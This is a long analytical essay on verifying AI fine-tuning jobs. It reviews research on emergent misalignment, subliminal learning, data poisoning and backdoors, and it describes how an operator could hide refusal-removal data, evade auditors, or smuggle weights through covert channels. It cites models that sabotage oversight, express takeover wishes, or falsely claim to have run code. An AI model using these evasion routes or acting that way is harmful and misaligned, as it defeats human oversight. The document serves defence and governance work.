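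The most direct evidence against judging data by content alone comes from *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, October 2026), which compared ordinary instruction data with a purpose-built set whose questions and answers were all harmless. On a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help with harm), Llama-3.1-8B's responses to a set of harmful requests averaged 1.13 after training on the ordinary data, 2.82 after the purpose-built data and 4.64 after openly harmful data. Two smaller models showed the same pattern. Llama Guard flagged 0.6% of the ordinary examples and none of the purpose-built ones, so a regulator who compared those two rates would have preferred the more damaging data set.

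The researchers attribute the effect to the change in behaviour that an example requires, which depends on how the starting model would have responded as well as on the text. A classifier given only the data can't measure this. An operator could exploit the effect deliberately. For an honest operator, the result for ordinary data is reassuring, because 1.13 is barely above the model's score of 1.01 before any fine-tuning.

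### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world, though the training data contained nothing of the kind. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the rate of malicious answers was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected after seeing interesting results, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

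In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, and the broad effect largely disappeared. A reviewer who looked only for flaws in the code would have judged the two data sets equally bad.

A test of refusals may not detect the problem either, because the malicious answers are mostly responses to harmless questions, as Rao and colleagues point out.

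Researchers at OpenAI found the effect in fields unrelated to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. Training GPT-4o on the incorrect answers, but not the correct ones, made it broadly misaligned. A model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than obvious ones, and they are harder for a reviewer to spot.

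Later replications showed that many models do not show the effect consistently. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o and then trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, with two seeds each. Only two models, both with over 200 billion weights, became significantly more misaligned with both seeds. Three others did with just one seed. On a ten-point scale, the insecure version of Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.99 points worse than the secure one with the first seed, which was not statistically significant, and a significant 2.06 points worse with the second. Training on reckless medical advice, however, made all 12 models worse. The researchers point out that medical advice is much closer to the harms their test covered.

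The length of training also mattered. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model tested, had learned 93% of the coding task after eight of 40 steps but showed no significant misalignment until later. Two certificates that differed only in the number of steps could therefore describe a well-behaved model and a misaligned one.

The source of the data also matters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for texts linked to the misaligned behaviour and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those human-written texts did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers with the same content did. A regulator might well have considered the villain stories the more dangerous of the two.

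### Could the regulator predict the damage?

A popular explanation is that bad examples strengthen a character the model learned in earlier training. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found a pattern in GPT-4o's internal activity that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that blocking a similar set of patterns throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. This would explain why the stated purpose of the code matters so much, since a teacher showing a mistake is a different character from a programmer planting one.

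Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute this account and consider the effect predictable. Their method uses the original model, before any fine-tuning:

1. Run the model on the training prompts and average its internal states.
2. Run it on a new prompt and measure how far its internal state is from that average.
3. Expect more malicious answers after fine-tuning the closer the new prompt is to the training data.

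Across 12 combinations of model and data, the average rank correlation between distance and malice was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect prediction. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, with the same content cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average. Models that were only instructed to play an evil character showed no such link with distance, which Li and colleagues take as evidence against the persona explanation.

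This is the best argument that full records could predict behaviour, because the method needs only the starting weights and the data. But all 12 combinations used data that researchers already knew to cause misalignment, and the published correlations come from whichever layer of each model gave the best result. The method indicates where damage will be worst if there is any, but it has not been shown to tell a harmful data set from a harmless one, which is what an approver needs. It could still help an approver choose which questions to ask the finished model.

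Even after training, the damage is difficult to measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that the misalignment rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the questions, and that two models with similar rates can misbehave in very different ways. Even an accurate prediction of the overall rate could therefore miss the behaviour that matters to the regulator.

### Data written by another model

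In all these cases an expert might at least find something suspicious in the data. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, describe a case where there seems to be nothing to find. They first published the result in 2025 and call the effect subliminal learning. The main experiment on misalignment worked like this:

1. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which made it misaligned. This model was the teacher.
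2. The teacher wrote 30,000 continuations of number sequences.
3. They removed everything that wasn't a plain list of numbers, as well as any list containing one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists.
5. They asked the student eight neutral questions, 200 times each.

Almost 10% of the student's answers were misaligned, including calls for crime and violence. The original model gave no such answers, and students of well-behaved teachers gave them less than 1% of the time. The test questions asked for short lists of words, to resemble the training format, so the rate in ordinary conversation may differ.

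The effect also occurred with more realistic data. The same teacher solved school mathematics problems and wrote out its reasoning. Cloud and colleagues discarded 56% of the solutions, keeping only correct ones that another model judged free of any sign of misalignment. Students trained on those that remained gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time.

A teacher passes on its traits only if the student starts from the same base model, or from one that behaves very similarly. In a simpler version of the experiment, a teacher told to love owls raised the rate at which its student named the owl as its favourite animal from 12% to over 60%. GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5-7B could not reliably pass such preferences to each other, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could. An OpenAI developer has reportedly confirmed that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o share a starting point.

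Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain the condition. Suppose the teacher's weights have moved from the shared starting point by a small amount Δ_T. On any input, this changes the teacher's output by about JΔ_T, where J is a matrix that describes how sensitive the output is to each weight. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its weights change by

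Δ_S = ηJᵀJΔ_T,

where η is a positive number that sets the size of the step. The overlap between the two changes is

Δ_T · Δ_S = η‖JΔ_T‖²,

which can't be negative. The student therefore moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, or in rare cases at right angles to it, whatever the input was about. If the two models start from different weights, this reasoning no longer applies. The theorem covers a single very small step, so it doesn't say how much of a trait survives a whole fine-tune. In the experiments some traits did not pass on at all, and the results were less consistent in the open models.

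Subliminal learning may also account for part of emergent misalignment, as Cloud and colleagues note. In the OpenAI experiments, for instance, the researchers trained GPT-4o on bad advice that GPT-4o had written. But subliminal learning can't be the whole explanation. The OpenAI team also produced misalignment with reinforcement learning, where the model learned from scores instead of another model's text, and the artificial questions and answers that Vetter and colleagues used worked even across different models.

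An honest operator could easily meet the condition by accident. Suppose it has few real conversations and uses last year's customer-support model to generate more. If both fine-tunes start from the same base model, any unwanted behaviour in the older model could carry over to the new one, even if a reviewer reads every conversation and finds nothing wrong. The certificate should therefore name the model that wrote each part of the data, and the regulator should ask how the operator made that model. Cloud and colleagues also conclude that safety evaluations may need to examine where models and training data came from.

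### What developers see with full access

An AI developer already has all the information that a perfect run certificate would give a regulator. Recent accounts suggest that developers' own models still surprise them, which would rarely happen if these records were enough to predict behaviour.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tried several ways of improving the behaviour of older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero in a test with fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AIs behaving well. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Someone reading the data would probably have expected these cases to help most,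 because they looked most like the problem.

The results show that good behaviour can also spread beyond the training examples, but developers can't count on it. Bad behaviour can spread unevenly too. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI also studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. Reward hacking on real coding tasks led to more deception and sabotage of oversight, but not to broad misalignment. A developer that tested only for broad misalignment would have missed the change.

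### What full records make possible

Reading the data is still worthwhile, because openly harmful examples do by far the most damage. When Qi and colleagues trained on ten such examples, the share of worst-scoring answers rose from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50.0% for Llama-2. The ordinary data sets had much smaller effects, although they contained thousands of examples. A regulator who can rule out openly harmful data, the most direct way of training refusals away, has good reason to consider a catastrophic loss less likely.

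Records also let the regulator insist on safer settings. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code training of GPT-4o with steps 3% of the default size. The model still learned almost all of the task, but its misalignment fell by 76.5%. Another option is to mix refusals into the training data. When Qi and colleagues added 500 safety examples to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of worst answers was 19.7% instead of 31.8%, still well above the original 5.5%. Adding 1,000 examples worked no better than adding 500.

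Even a method designed to protect safeguards doesn't always work. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, which adjusts an adapter after training to keep it closer to the changes that originally made the model safe. It usually reduced harmful answers. But when Qwen-3-8B was fine-tuned on science questions, the share of harmful answers was 5.7% with an ordinary adapter and at least 6.6% with SafeLoRA, and the SafeLoRA version also did worse at science. Even if a certificate truthfully stated that the operator had used SafeLoRA, the regulator would still need to check the resulting model.

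The greatest advantage of full records may be that they let others repeat a fine-tune as an experiment. If a model refuses less than it should, the regulator can run the training again without the suspicious part of the data, with a different seed, or with fewer steps, and see what changes. At the earlier estimate of 15 minutes per run for Llama-3.1-8B, 20 variations would take about five hours on one machine. Without the records, the regulator could tell that something had gone wrong but would have to guess why.

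Repeated runs can also help with customers who retrain every month. Suppose the regulator trains 20 models that differ only in their seeds, and all 20 pass its refusal test. It can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 14% of seeds would produce a model that fails. This is useful evidence about the recipe, but it isn't strong enough to justify skipping the test for next month's model, especially as the conversations will have changed too. The run certificate records how the operator made the model, but the regulator will only partly know how the model behaves until someone tests it.

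## How could removal data be hidden in an approved job, and what would catch it?

The operators discussed so far mostly meant no harm, but a verifier also has to plan for one that wants to remove the model's refusals and knows it will have to show its records. Such an operator could hide the cause of the removal in five places, and evidence that exposes it in one place may not expose it in another.

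| Where the cause sits | What could expose it | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| A few harmful examples in a large data set | Checking every example | A limit on the harmful percentage |
| Data whose purpose reviewers don't recognise | Studying the data and the finished model together | Reviewing examples one at a time |
| Training code or reward settings | Reading the code, or repeating the job with a standard program | Any review of the data |
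| A starting checkpoint that someone had already altered | Checking its hash against the approved list, or searching the checkpoint for backdoors | Comparing the model before and after the fine-tune |
| A change after the certified run | Hashes of everything the serving machine loads | The run certificate, or tests of the submitted file |

### A few bad examples among many

Suppose a customer-support job has 100,000 examples, of which 100 are harmful. A reviewer who reads 3,000 examples picked at random has a 97% chance of missing any particular one. The chance of missing all 100 is about

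0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048,

so the reviewer will come across at least one with 95% probability. That is a good result for reading 3% of the data, but it assumes that the reviewer recognises a harmful example on sight. If the reviewer recognises only half of them, the probability falls to 78%.

The chance of finding a harmful example falls much further if there are fewer of them. With ten, which were enough to weaken refusals in earlier experiments, the reviewer would find at least one only 26% of the time. Getting back to 95% would mean reading about 26,000 examples, which would take over 400 hours at a minute each. It makes more sense to run a classifier on the whole data set and have people read what it flags.

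The rule for responding to harmful examples matters just as much. The sample of 3,000 will contain about three of the 100 harmful examples, or 0.1% of the sample. If the regulator allows up to 1% flagged data, the job passes with all 100 still in it, even though the reviewer has found some of them. Under that limit, the job could contain as many as 1,000 harmful examples and still pass.

### Why the number matters more than the share

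Percentage limits make sense if clean data dilute the effect of bad data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this with backdoors. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models more text. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

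A hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough to make the backdoor work in models of every size, even though the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Souly and colleagues found much the same in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Increasing the data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how well the backdoor worked. The curve they fitted to the Llama results implies that this increase adds only about three to the number of poisoned examples needed. In a milder test, the trigger made GPT-3.5 Turbo switch to German. The success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether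 the data set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

A 1% limit on bad examples would have stopped the German backdoor in the smallest of these jobs, where it allows only ten. In the largest, it allows 1,000, over ten times as many as the backdoor needed. The limit allows more bad examples as the data set grows, but the number needed hardly changes.

Adding clean data can even strengthen a planted behaviour. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) tried to plant the same behaviour, answering in German, by training a small model on 5,000 altered examples, but the model never showed it. When they added 100,000 similar clean examples, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the trigger was present. The effect required a minimum number of altered examples, and they saw it only in small models. But a regulator who tests a suspicious part of the data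 by training on it alone could get a reassuring result that doesn't hold for the whole job.

These figures support only limited conclusions. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the poisoning study, says the main experiments tested simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. Further training also weakened the backdoors. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 extra examples of the right behaviour cut the switching to German to below 30%, so a regulator might require a round of safety training at the end of every job. With 1,000 examples in all, the number of poisoned ones needed to pass 80% ranged from 20 to 90, depending on the size of the training steps, so no fixed number of bad examples is safe for every training setup.

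The simplest rule is to allow no confirmed harmful examples and have people check whatever the classifier flags. If the classifier wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 conversations, people would have to read about 100 harmless ones in a job of this size.

### Data and code that look innocent

Research has shown that a data set can get past reviewers who judge each example separately, and this can happen to honest operators too. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites findings that fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples can severely weaken safeguards, and notes that toxicity detectors can miss such examples entirely. Subliminal learning is even harder for a reviewer to catch, because the text may contain nothing to recognise.

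A verifier could score each training example by its effect on the model. *DataShield* (2026) measures how far each example shifts the model's internal state in the direction associated with complying. In tests comparing models trained on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples with models trained on the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones, the scores identified both the examples that damaged safeguards and those that helped preserve them. Computing the scores requires the starting model, but protected hardware could run the computation and release only the result. The tests used ordinary public data, so they don't show how well the method would work against someone trying to defeat it.

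Checking the data won't reveal a fault in the code. The regulator could approve a few standard training programs and let the operator choose only the data and some settings within fixed ranges. This should work for most customer-support jobs. If an operator needs its own program, the regulator can use a standard program to train a second model on the same data, then compare how often the two models refuse. A large gap would suggest a problem in the operator's code or its settings.

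Reinforcement learning needs another check, because the model learns from a program that scores its answers. The verifier can give that program a dangerous request with two answers, one that refuses and one that complies. If the compliant answer scores higher, training with the program will tend to remove refusals, even if the training prompts are harmless. Someone still has to read the program, since it might score unusual inputs differently from the ones in the test.

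### Auditing the whole job

An auditor can make better sense of harmless-looking data if it also has the finished model. For example, if an odd phrase recurs in the training examples, the auditor can try that phrase on the model. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes an automated auditor that works this way. The auditor is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, that can access the training data and the model before and after fine-tuning. It investigates for about 20 turns, then gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

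They tested it on five harmless fine-tunes and eight harmful ones. The harmful ones were based on published attacks, and all had passed OpenAI's existing checks. The table shows the share of audits of the harmful jobs that raised an alarm at three thresholds, each with a different false-alarm rate.

| What the auditor could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
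| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| A fixed test with harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| The training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data, questions and a test adapted to the data | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Ten pooled audits with data and questions | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

The methods worked much better together than separately. Questioning the models barely helped an auditor who hadn't seen the data, because most of the harmful fine-tunes behaved well under ordinary questioning. In one fine-tune, only 1% of the training examples were harmful, and the auditor usually missed them when it read a few lines at a time. It succeeded when other copies of a language model first summarised every part of the data set. Pooling several auditors' results helped because a single auditor sometimes fixated on an early idea. *Building and evaluating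 alignment auditing agents* describes the same weakness in agents trying to find a model's hidden goal. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many raised this to 42%.

If 120 of 120,000 jobs a year were bad, an auditor with all the tools and a 1% false-alarm rate would catch about 67 of them and miss 53. It would also flag around 1,200 good jobs, so a flagged job would have about a 1 in 19 chance of being bad. That makes a flag a useful reason to look more closely, but the audit would be poor as the only barrier. Egler and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could still frequently get through.

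The false-alarm rates are also less certain than they look, because they come from repeated audits of the same five harmless jobs, and a sixth might have set off the alarm every time. But the auditor used a 2025 model, and current models are much more capable. Egler and colleagues tried to distract the auditor with misleading data and failed, though they expect a more sophisticated adversary might succeed.

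Some of the jobs counted as false alarms did weaken the model's refusals. One benign job taught a model Kashmiri, a language with little available training text, and afterwards the model occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests. An auditor looking for bad intentions should let this job pass, but the regulator should count the alarm as correct because it wants to know whether the model still refuses such requests.

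A poor test result doesn't show that the operator meant to remove safeguards. Harmless data can also weaken refusals, and Fraser and colleagues found that repeating the same test on the same model gave noticeably different scores. A regulator can reject a model based on its answers alone, but needs other evidence, such as harmful examples in the committed data, to accuse the operator of deliberate concealment.

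### Signs inside the model

An auditor can also compare the two models' internal states. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) runs both models on 10 to 30 ordinary prompts and takes the difference between their internal states. A separate network splits that difference into features and drops those that reflect style. The score is the size of what remains. Parekh used models with half a billion weights and replaced a small share of their training examples with harmful medical advice.

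When 1% of the training examples were poisoned, the scores separated poisoned models from clean ones perfectly, with a threshold that kept false alarms below 2.5%. A method that searched the models' exaggerated answers found nothing until the share reached 7.5%. The scores' result is encouraging for catching a few bad examples among many, but the customer-support job hides only 100, a tenth of the 1,000 that would make up 1% of its data.

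The method did less well on one larger model, where the AUC was about 0.82 out of 1, and on small adapters, where it was between 0.82 and 0.86. Parekh argues that a small adapter also limits how much harm an attacker can plant, but even a rank-one change to the right matrices can stop a model from refusing. Many approved jobs would train adapters, and nobody has yet tried the method on a very large model.

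If the training data must stay secret even from the auditor, the auditor can still compare the outputs of the original and fine-tuned models. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) looks for a task on which fine-tuning introduced biased content, using the probabilities that the two models give to the five most likely next tokens. The auditor must list candidate tasks beforehand, and the method assumes that the affected task is on the list.

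### A starting checkpoint that was already bad

All these comparisons assume that the original model is sound. If it already has a backdoor, the fine-tune may add nothing suspicious, and comparing the two models won't reveal the backdoor because both have it. The run certificate has the same limitation, since the scheme by Liu and Sharma assumes that the verifier holds the true starting weights. Checking their hash against the approved list rules out a secret substitution, but the approver may have missed the backdoor when it tested that checkpoint.

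The verifier then needs a method that works on a single model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that looks for backdoors without being given the trigger, though it needs access to the weights. Models tend to memorise the examples used to train a backdoor into them, so the scanner can get them to leak fragments of those examples. It then uses distinctive patterns in the model's output probabilities and attention, which appear when a trigger is present, to help pick out the real trigger from the leaked text.

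A more unusual test is to train the suspect model a little further. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, start from the idea that a model which already has a hidden habit needs only a nudge to show it everywhere. The auditor takes a copy of the model and proceeds as follows:

1. Train it briefly on open examples of the feared behaviour, without any trigger, and let only a small random share of the weights change.
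2. Do the same with another copy in which all the trainable weights can change.
3. Divide the amount of the behaviour in the first copy by the amount in the second.
4. Compare the result with that of a clean model, or with the result for a behaviour that the model isn't likely to have.

Researchers made five models with hidden bad habits, such as leaving out obvious risks, and a twin of each without the habit. Ten kinds of manipulative prompt did not distinguish the models from their twins, but training 5% of the weights distinguished all five pairs. The method also detected a habit nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it never ran. It scored 0.64 for this habit and zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs.

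The test suits a regulator who knows which behaviour to look for but not what triggers it. Kane and colleagues didn't compare it with other methods in a realistic audit or try it on removed refusals. It may not work well on removed refusals, because ordinary chat models lose their refusals after very little harmful training. A clean model might therefore respond to the nudge nearly as fast as one with a backdoor.

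Any of these tests could be less reliable against a model trained to resist it. Researchers can measure this with *AuditBench*, a collection of test models. According to Anthropic, it contains 56 versions of one large Llama model, covering 14 hidden behaviours, and all were further trained to be less likely to disclose the behaviour when asked. *AuditBench* (2026) reports that the way a model learned its hidden behaviour can make it systematically easier or harder to audit. Regulators therefore shouldn't directly use a detection rate measured on only one kind of test model in their calculations.

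### What a complete run certificate closes

Suppose the certificate covers the starting weights, all the data, the code, the settings and the finished weights, and the verifier has checked every step. The operator can then no longer train on undeclared examples without risking a mismatch, which Liu and Sharma's replay checks detect. It also cannot start from an unapproved checkpoint, because the certificate contains the hash of the one it used.

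The certificate doesn't cover changes made after the run, but its last entry is the hash of the finished weights. If the serving machine loads only files with certified hashes, and its attestation also covers adapters, prompts and cache settings, changes can't be hidden at this stage either.

The certificate doesn't help the verifier understand what the operator has declared. An accurate certificate can still cover harmful examples that the classifier missed, data whose purpose went unrecognised, a misleading scoring program, or an approved checkpoint with an undiscovered backdoor.

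However, committing to the data and code does preserve the evidence, because the operator can't quietly replace them later. If the rules require the operator to keep those files, a regulator that gets a better auditor next year can run it on this year's jobs. An operator hiding removal data would then have to get it past future auditors as well as the present one.

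## What else would a working scheme need, and who would approve the changes?

None of the checks described so far is enough on its own, but a regulator can arrange them so that one covers the gaps in another. Suppose the operator wants to fine-tune its approved model on 30,000 customer-support conversations. The whole procedure could have seven steps:

| Step | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| 1. The regulator checks that the starting weights have an approved hash | Starting from a model that has already lost its refusals |
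| 2. The operator publishes hashes of the data, code and settings before the run | Inventing an innocent explanation afterwards |
| 3. A classifier reads all the data inside protected hardware, and a person reads what it flags | Openly harmful examples |
| 4. The regulator repeats the run or checks its records | Training on something other than the declared data |
| 5. An approver tests the finished model with secret questions and searches it for backdoors | Refusals lost through data that looked harmless |
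| 6. The approver signs the new hash, with the test results and an expiry date | Passing off another file as the tested one |
| 7. The serving machines load only signed files, and also measure adapters, prompts and cache settings | Changes made after the run |

The order matters, because the operator has to commit to its data before it learns which classifier and questions the regulator will use.

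At the speeds given earlier, an honest job on a model with eight billion weights could pass the checks in a day if several machines share the refusal test. If the repeated run doesn't match, the regulator can treat the result as ambiguous instead of assuming a violation. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues list options that start with a request for clarification and go up to a focused investigation, a temporary pause and partial penalties.

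In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe a similar combination of assessing the training plan, proving that the run followed it, and evaluating the model. They also consider licensing the run in advance, with the hardware locked until it receives a training plan with a valid signature. This would prevent a bad run from starting, but the hardware would also have to detect any data or settings that differed from the plan, a capability they consider speculative. For small fine-tunes, it is simpler to let operators train freely and check each model before it goes into service.

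### Runs that nobody declares

A run certificate covers only the run that the operator declares. The operator could put the customer-support job through all seven steps while secretly training another copy of the model on harmful examples. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four goals, which help to locate this problem:

- The declared work took place as declared. Here, the 30,000 conversations really did produce the submitted checkpoint.
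- The declared work follows the rules. The conversations contain nothing forbidden, and the model still refuses dangerous requests.
- The operator's known machines did no undeclared work.
- The operator has no hidden machines.

The seven steps deal with declared work. They don't reveal a secret run, although step 7 keeps the resulting model off the registered serving machines.

An operator that wants to cheat will do it where it is least likely to be caught. Suppose the regulator would catch a false training record 99% of the time, forbidden data 90% of the time, and a run on a hidden machine 5% of the time. The operator will use the hidden machine, and its risk of being caught will be about 5% however good the other checks are.

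Small fine-tunes make this worse. Baker and colleagues designed their framework for work that occupies thousands of chips for months, and a 15-minute job on one machine is far below that scale. They note that the framework would cover a rule about 90% of a large model's training data but might not cover a rule about all of it, because an operator could break that rule with very little computing. Including ten harmful examples in a fine-tune would be a violation of this kind.

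The regulator therefore can't expect to find every secret fine-tune, but it can make the results harder to use. The main danger is a copy of the weights on a machine outside the scheme. Anyone can copy an open model, so the scheme can't help there. If the weights are secret, the operator could keep them encrypted so that only registered chips can decrypt them. Baker and colleagues think security features in the chips, or devices on the network, might extend verification to small-scale use in this way.

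### Hashing everything that enters and leaves

To benefit from a secret run in a large data centre, an operator has to get either the weights or the model's answers out of the building. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose recording all traffic between the data centre's computers and the outside world. A device on the connecting cables hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator stores the content. The verifier can later pick hashes at random, and the operator must produce the matching data in a secure facility. There, a separate system repeats the computation and checks that it gives the recorded output.

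If one answer in 1,000 secretly comes from a model without refusals, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of including at least one such answer. To catch the operator, the replay also has to distinguish this model's answers from the approved model's.

The design doesn't need a processor that both sides trust. A passive splitter in the fiber-optic cable to the verifier gives the operator a copy of everything the device sends, so the operator can confirm that the copy contains only hashes. Some parts of network messages can hold almost any number, so an operator could hide data there. The device overwrites those parts with random numbers that the two sides generate together. Each side commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and the device combines them bit by bit, writing a 1 where they differ and a 0 where they match. Neither side can control the result, because each commits before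 seeing the other's number.

Some leaks remain. Because of rounding differences, a replay can't confirm every word of a model's answers, and Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could use this slack to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. With 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 million bits a second in the worst case, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The operator could also send about 1,000 bits a day by faking hardware failures and choosing when they interrupt an answer.

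A fine-tune can be far smaller than a whole model. A rank-16 adapter for 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 takes up about 17 megabytes in BF16, so it could leak in under four seconds at the worst-case rate. Morris and colleagues improved a model's mathematics with 13 numbers, which take up 208 bits and could leak through fake failures alone in about five hours. But an operator with a copy of the base weights elsewhere could train a fine-tune there instead of smuggling one out. The device is more useful to the regulator for keeping the base weights inside the data centre and for exposing answers from an undeclared model.

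Cankaya and colleagues have not yet tested the device in hardware, although they expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small engineering team. The device doesn't prevent secret computing inside the building, and it works only if data has no other way out, such as a hidden radio. They also explicitly leave it to others to check whether declared work follows the rules. If an operator declared a fine-tune that removed refusals, all the hashes would match.

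### Hardware that can refuse

In step 7, server software decides whether to load a file, and the hardware only verifies the software. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving that decision to a separate processor, enclosed with the AI chip in a tamper-proof case. All data going to and from the chip would pass through this "guarantee processor", which could block work that breaks a rule. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

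These devices would help with copied weights, because a developer could encrypt a model so that it runs only on particular devices with the intended safeguards in place. They would also make it easier to withdraw an approval. The guarantee processor could require updated rules every three months, for example, and stop the chip if they don't arrive.

Harack and colleagues also describe hardware that keeps a permanent, timestamped log of every model loaded into memory. The log would reveal if an operator swapped models between two attestation reports.

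None of this is ready for a regulator to require. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) sets 2027 as the target for large-scale use. It also estimates that if manufacturers built the feature into new chips, those chips would displace older ones in leading AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after work began. Adding a device to existing chips would be faster, but an attacker might be able to detach it more easily. Until then, inspectors could do part of the work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that more access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet.

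### Who signs the list?

These measures protect the approved list from everyone except the people who control it. If the operator holds the signing key, it can approve a model whose safeguards it has removed, and its machines will load that model and correctly report a valid signature. The same can happen if a government that directs the operator holds the key.

Better hardware doesn't solve this. Petrie and colleagues say that anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states could set the rules for their devices. According to Baker and colleagues, the party that approves a chip's basic software today is typically the hardware vendor, though it may be feasible to transfer that authority to a verifier. The main candidates for signing an approved list have different weaknesses:

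| Who signs | Main attraction | Abuse it invites |
|---|---|---|
| The operator, with a regulator watching | No outsider can shut down the service | Approving a removal and accepting the penalty |
| A national regulator | Clear responsibility | Approving removals for its own government, or punishing a company the government dislikes |
| An independent laboratory | Expertise and no stake in the model | Lenient tests to keep a paying customer |
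| Several signers together | One corrupt signer can't approve a removal | Withholding a signature to extract concessions |
| An international body | No single government controls it | Deals among members at another member's expense |

There is a case for letting the operator sign. Harack and colleagues discuss a licensing system that the operator controls while the verifier sees every licence. The verifier can't block the removal of safeguards, but it learns of each removal and can respond. This may be the most that rival states would accept from each other, but a national regulator dealing with a company has no reason to settle for it.

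Joint signing reduces the power of any one party, but the number of signatures required is a trade-off. Suppose each of three signers has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a particular removal of safeguards and a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a particular honest fine-tune.

| Signatures needed | Chance that the removal gets through | Chance that the honest fine-tune is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 14% | 0.01% |
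| Any two | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.01% | 14% |

Requiring two signatures looks best in these figures, but they are based on the assumption that the signers make mistakes independently. If all three signers use the same test, they will all miss any backdoor that the test fails to detect. If one government can give orders to two of them, the second signature adds no protection against that government.

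Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, analyse voting on rules that restrict AI chips. They point out that if all signers must agree to a new restriction, the signer most willing to take risks effectively decides. Adding a model to an approved list grants a permission, so under the same rule the most cautious signer would decide. But withdrawing a model is a restriction, and one lenient signer could keep a faulty model in service. It makes sense to require several signatures to add a model and fewer to suspend one. The design by Petrie and Aarne would allow this, because different kinds of update can need different approvers.

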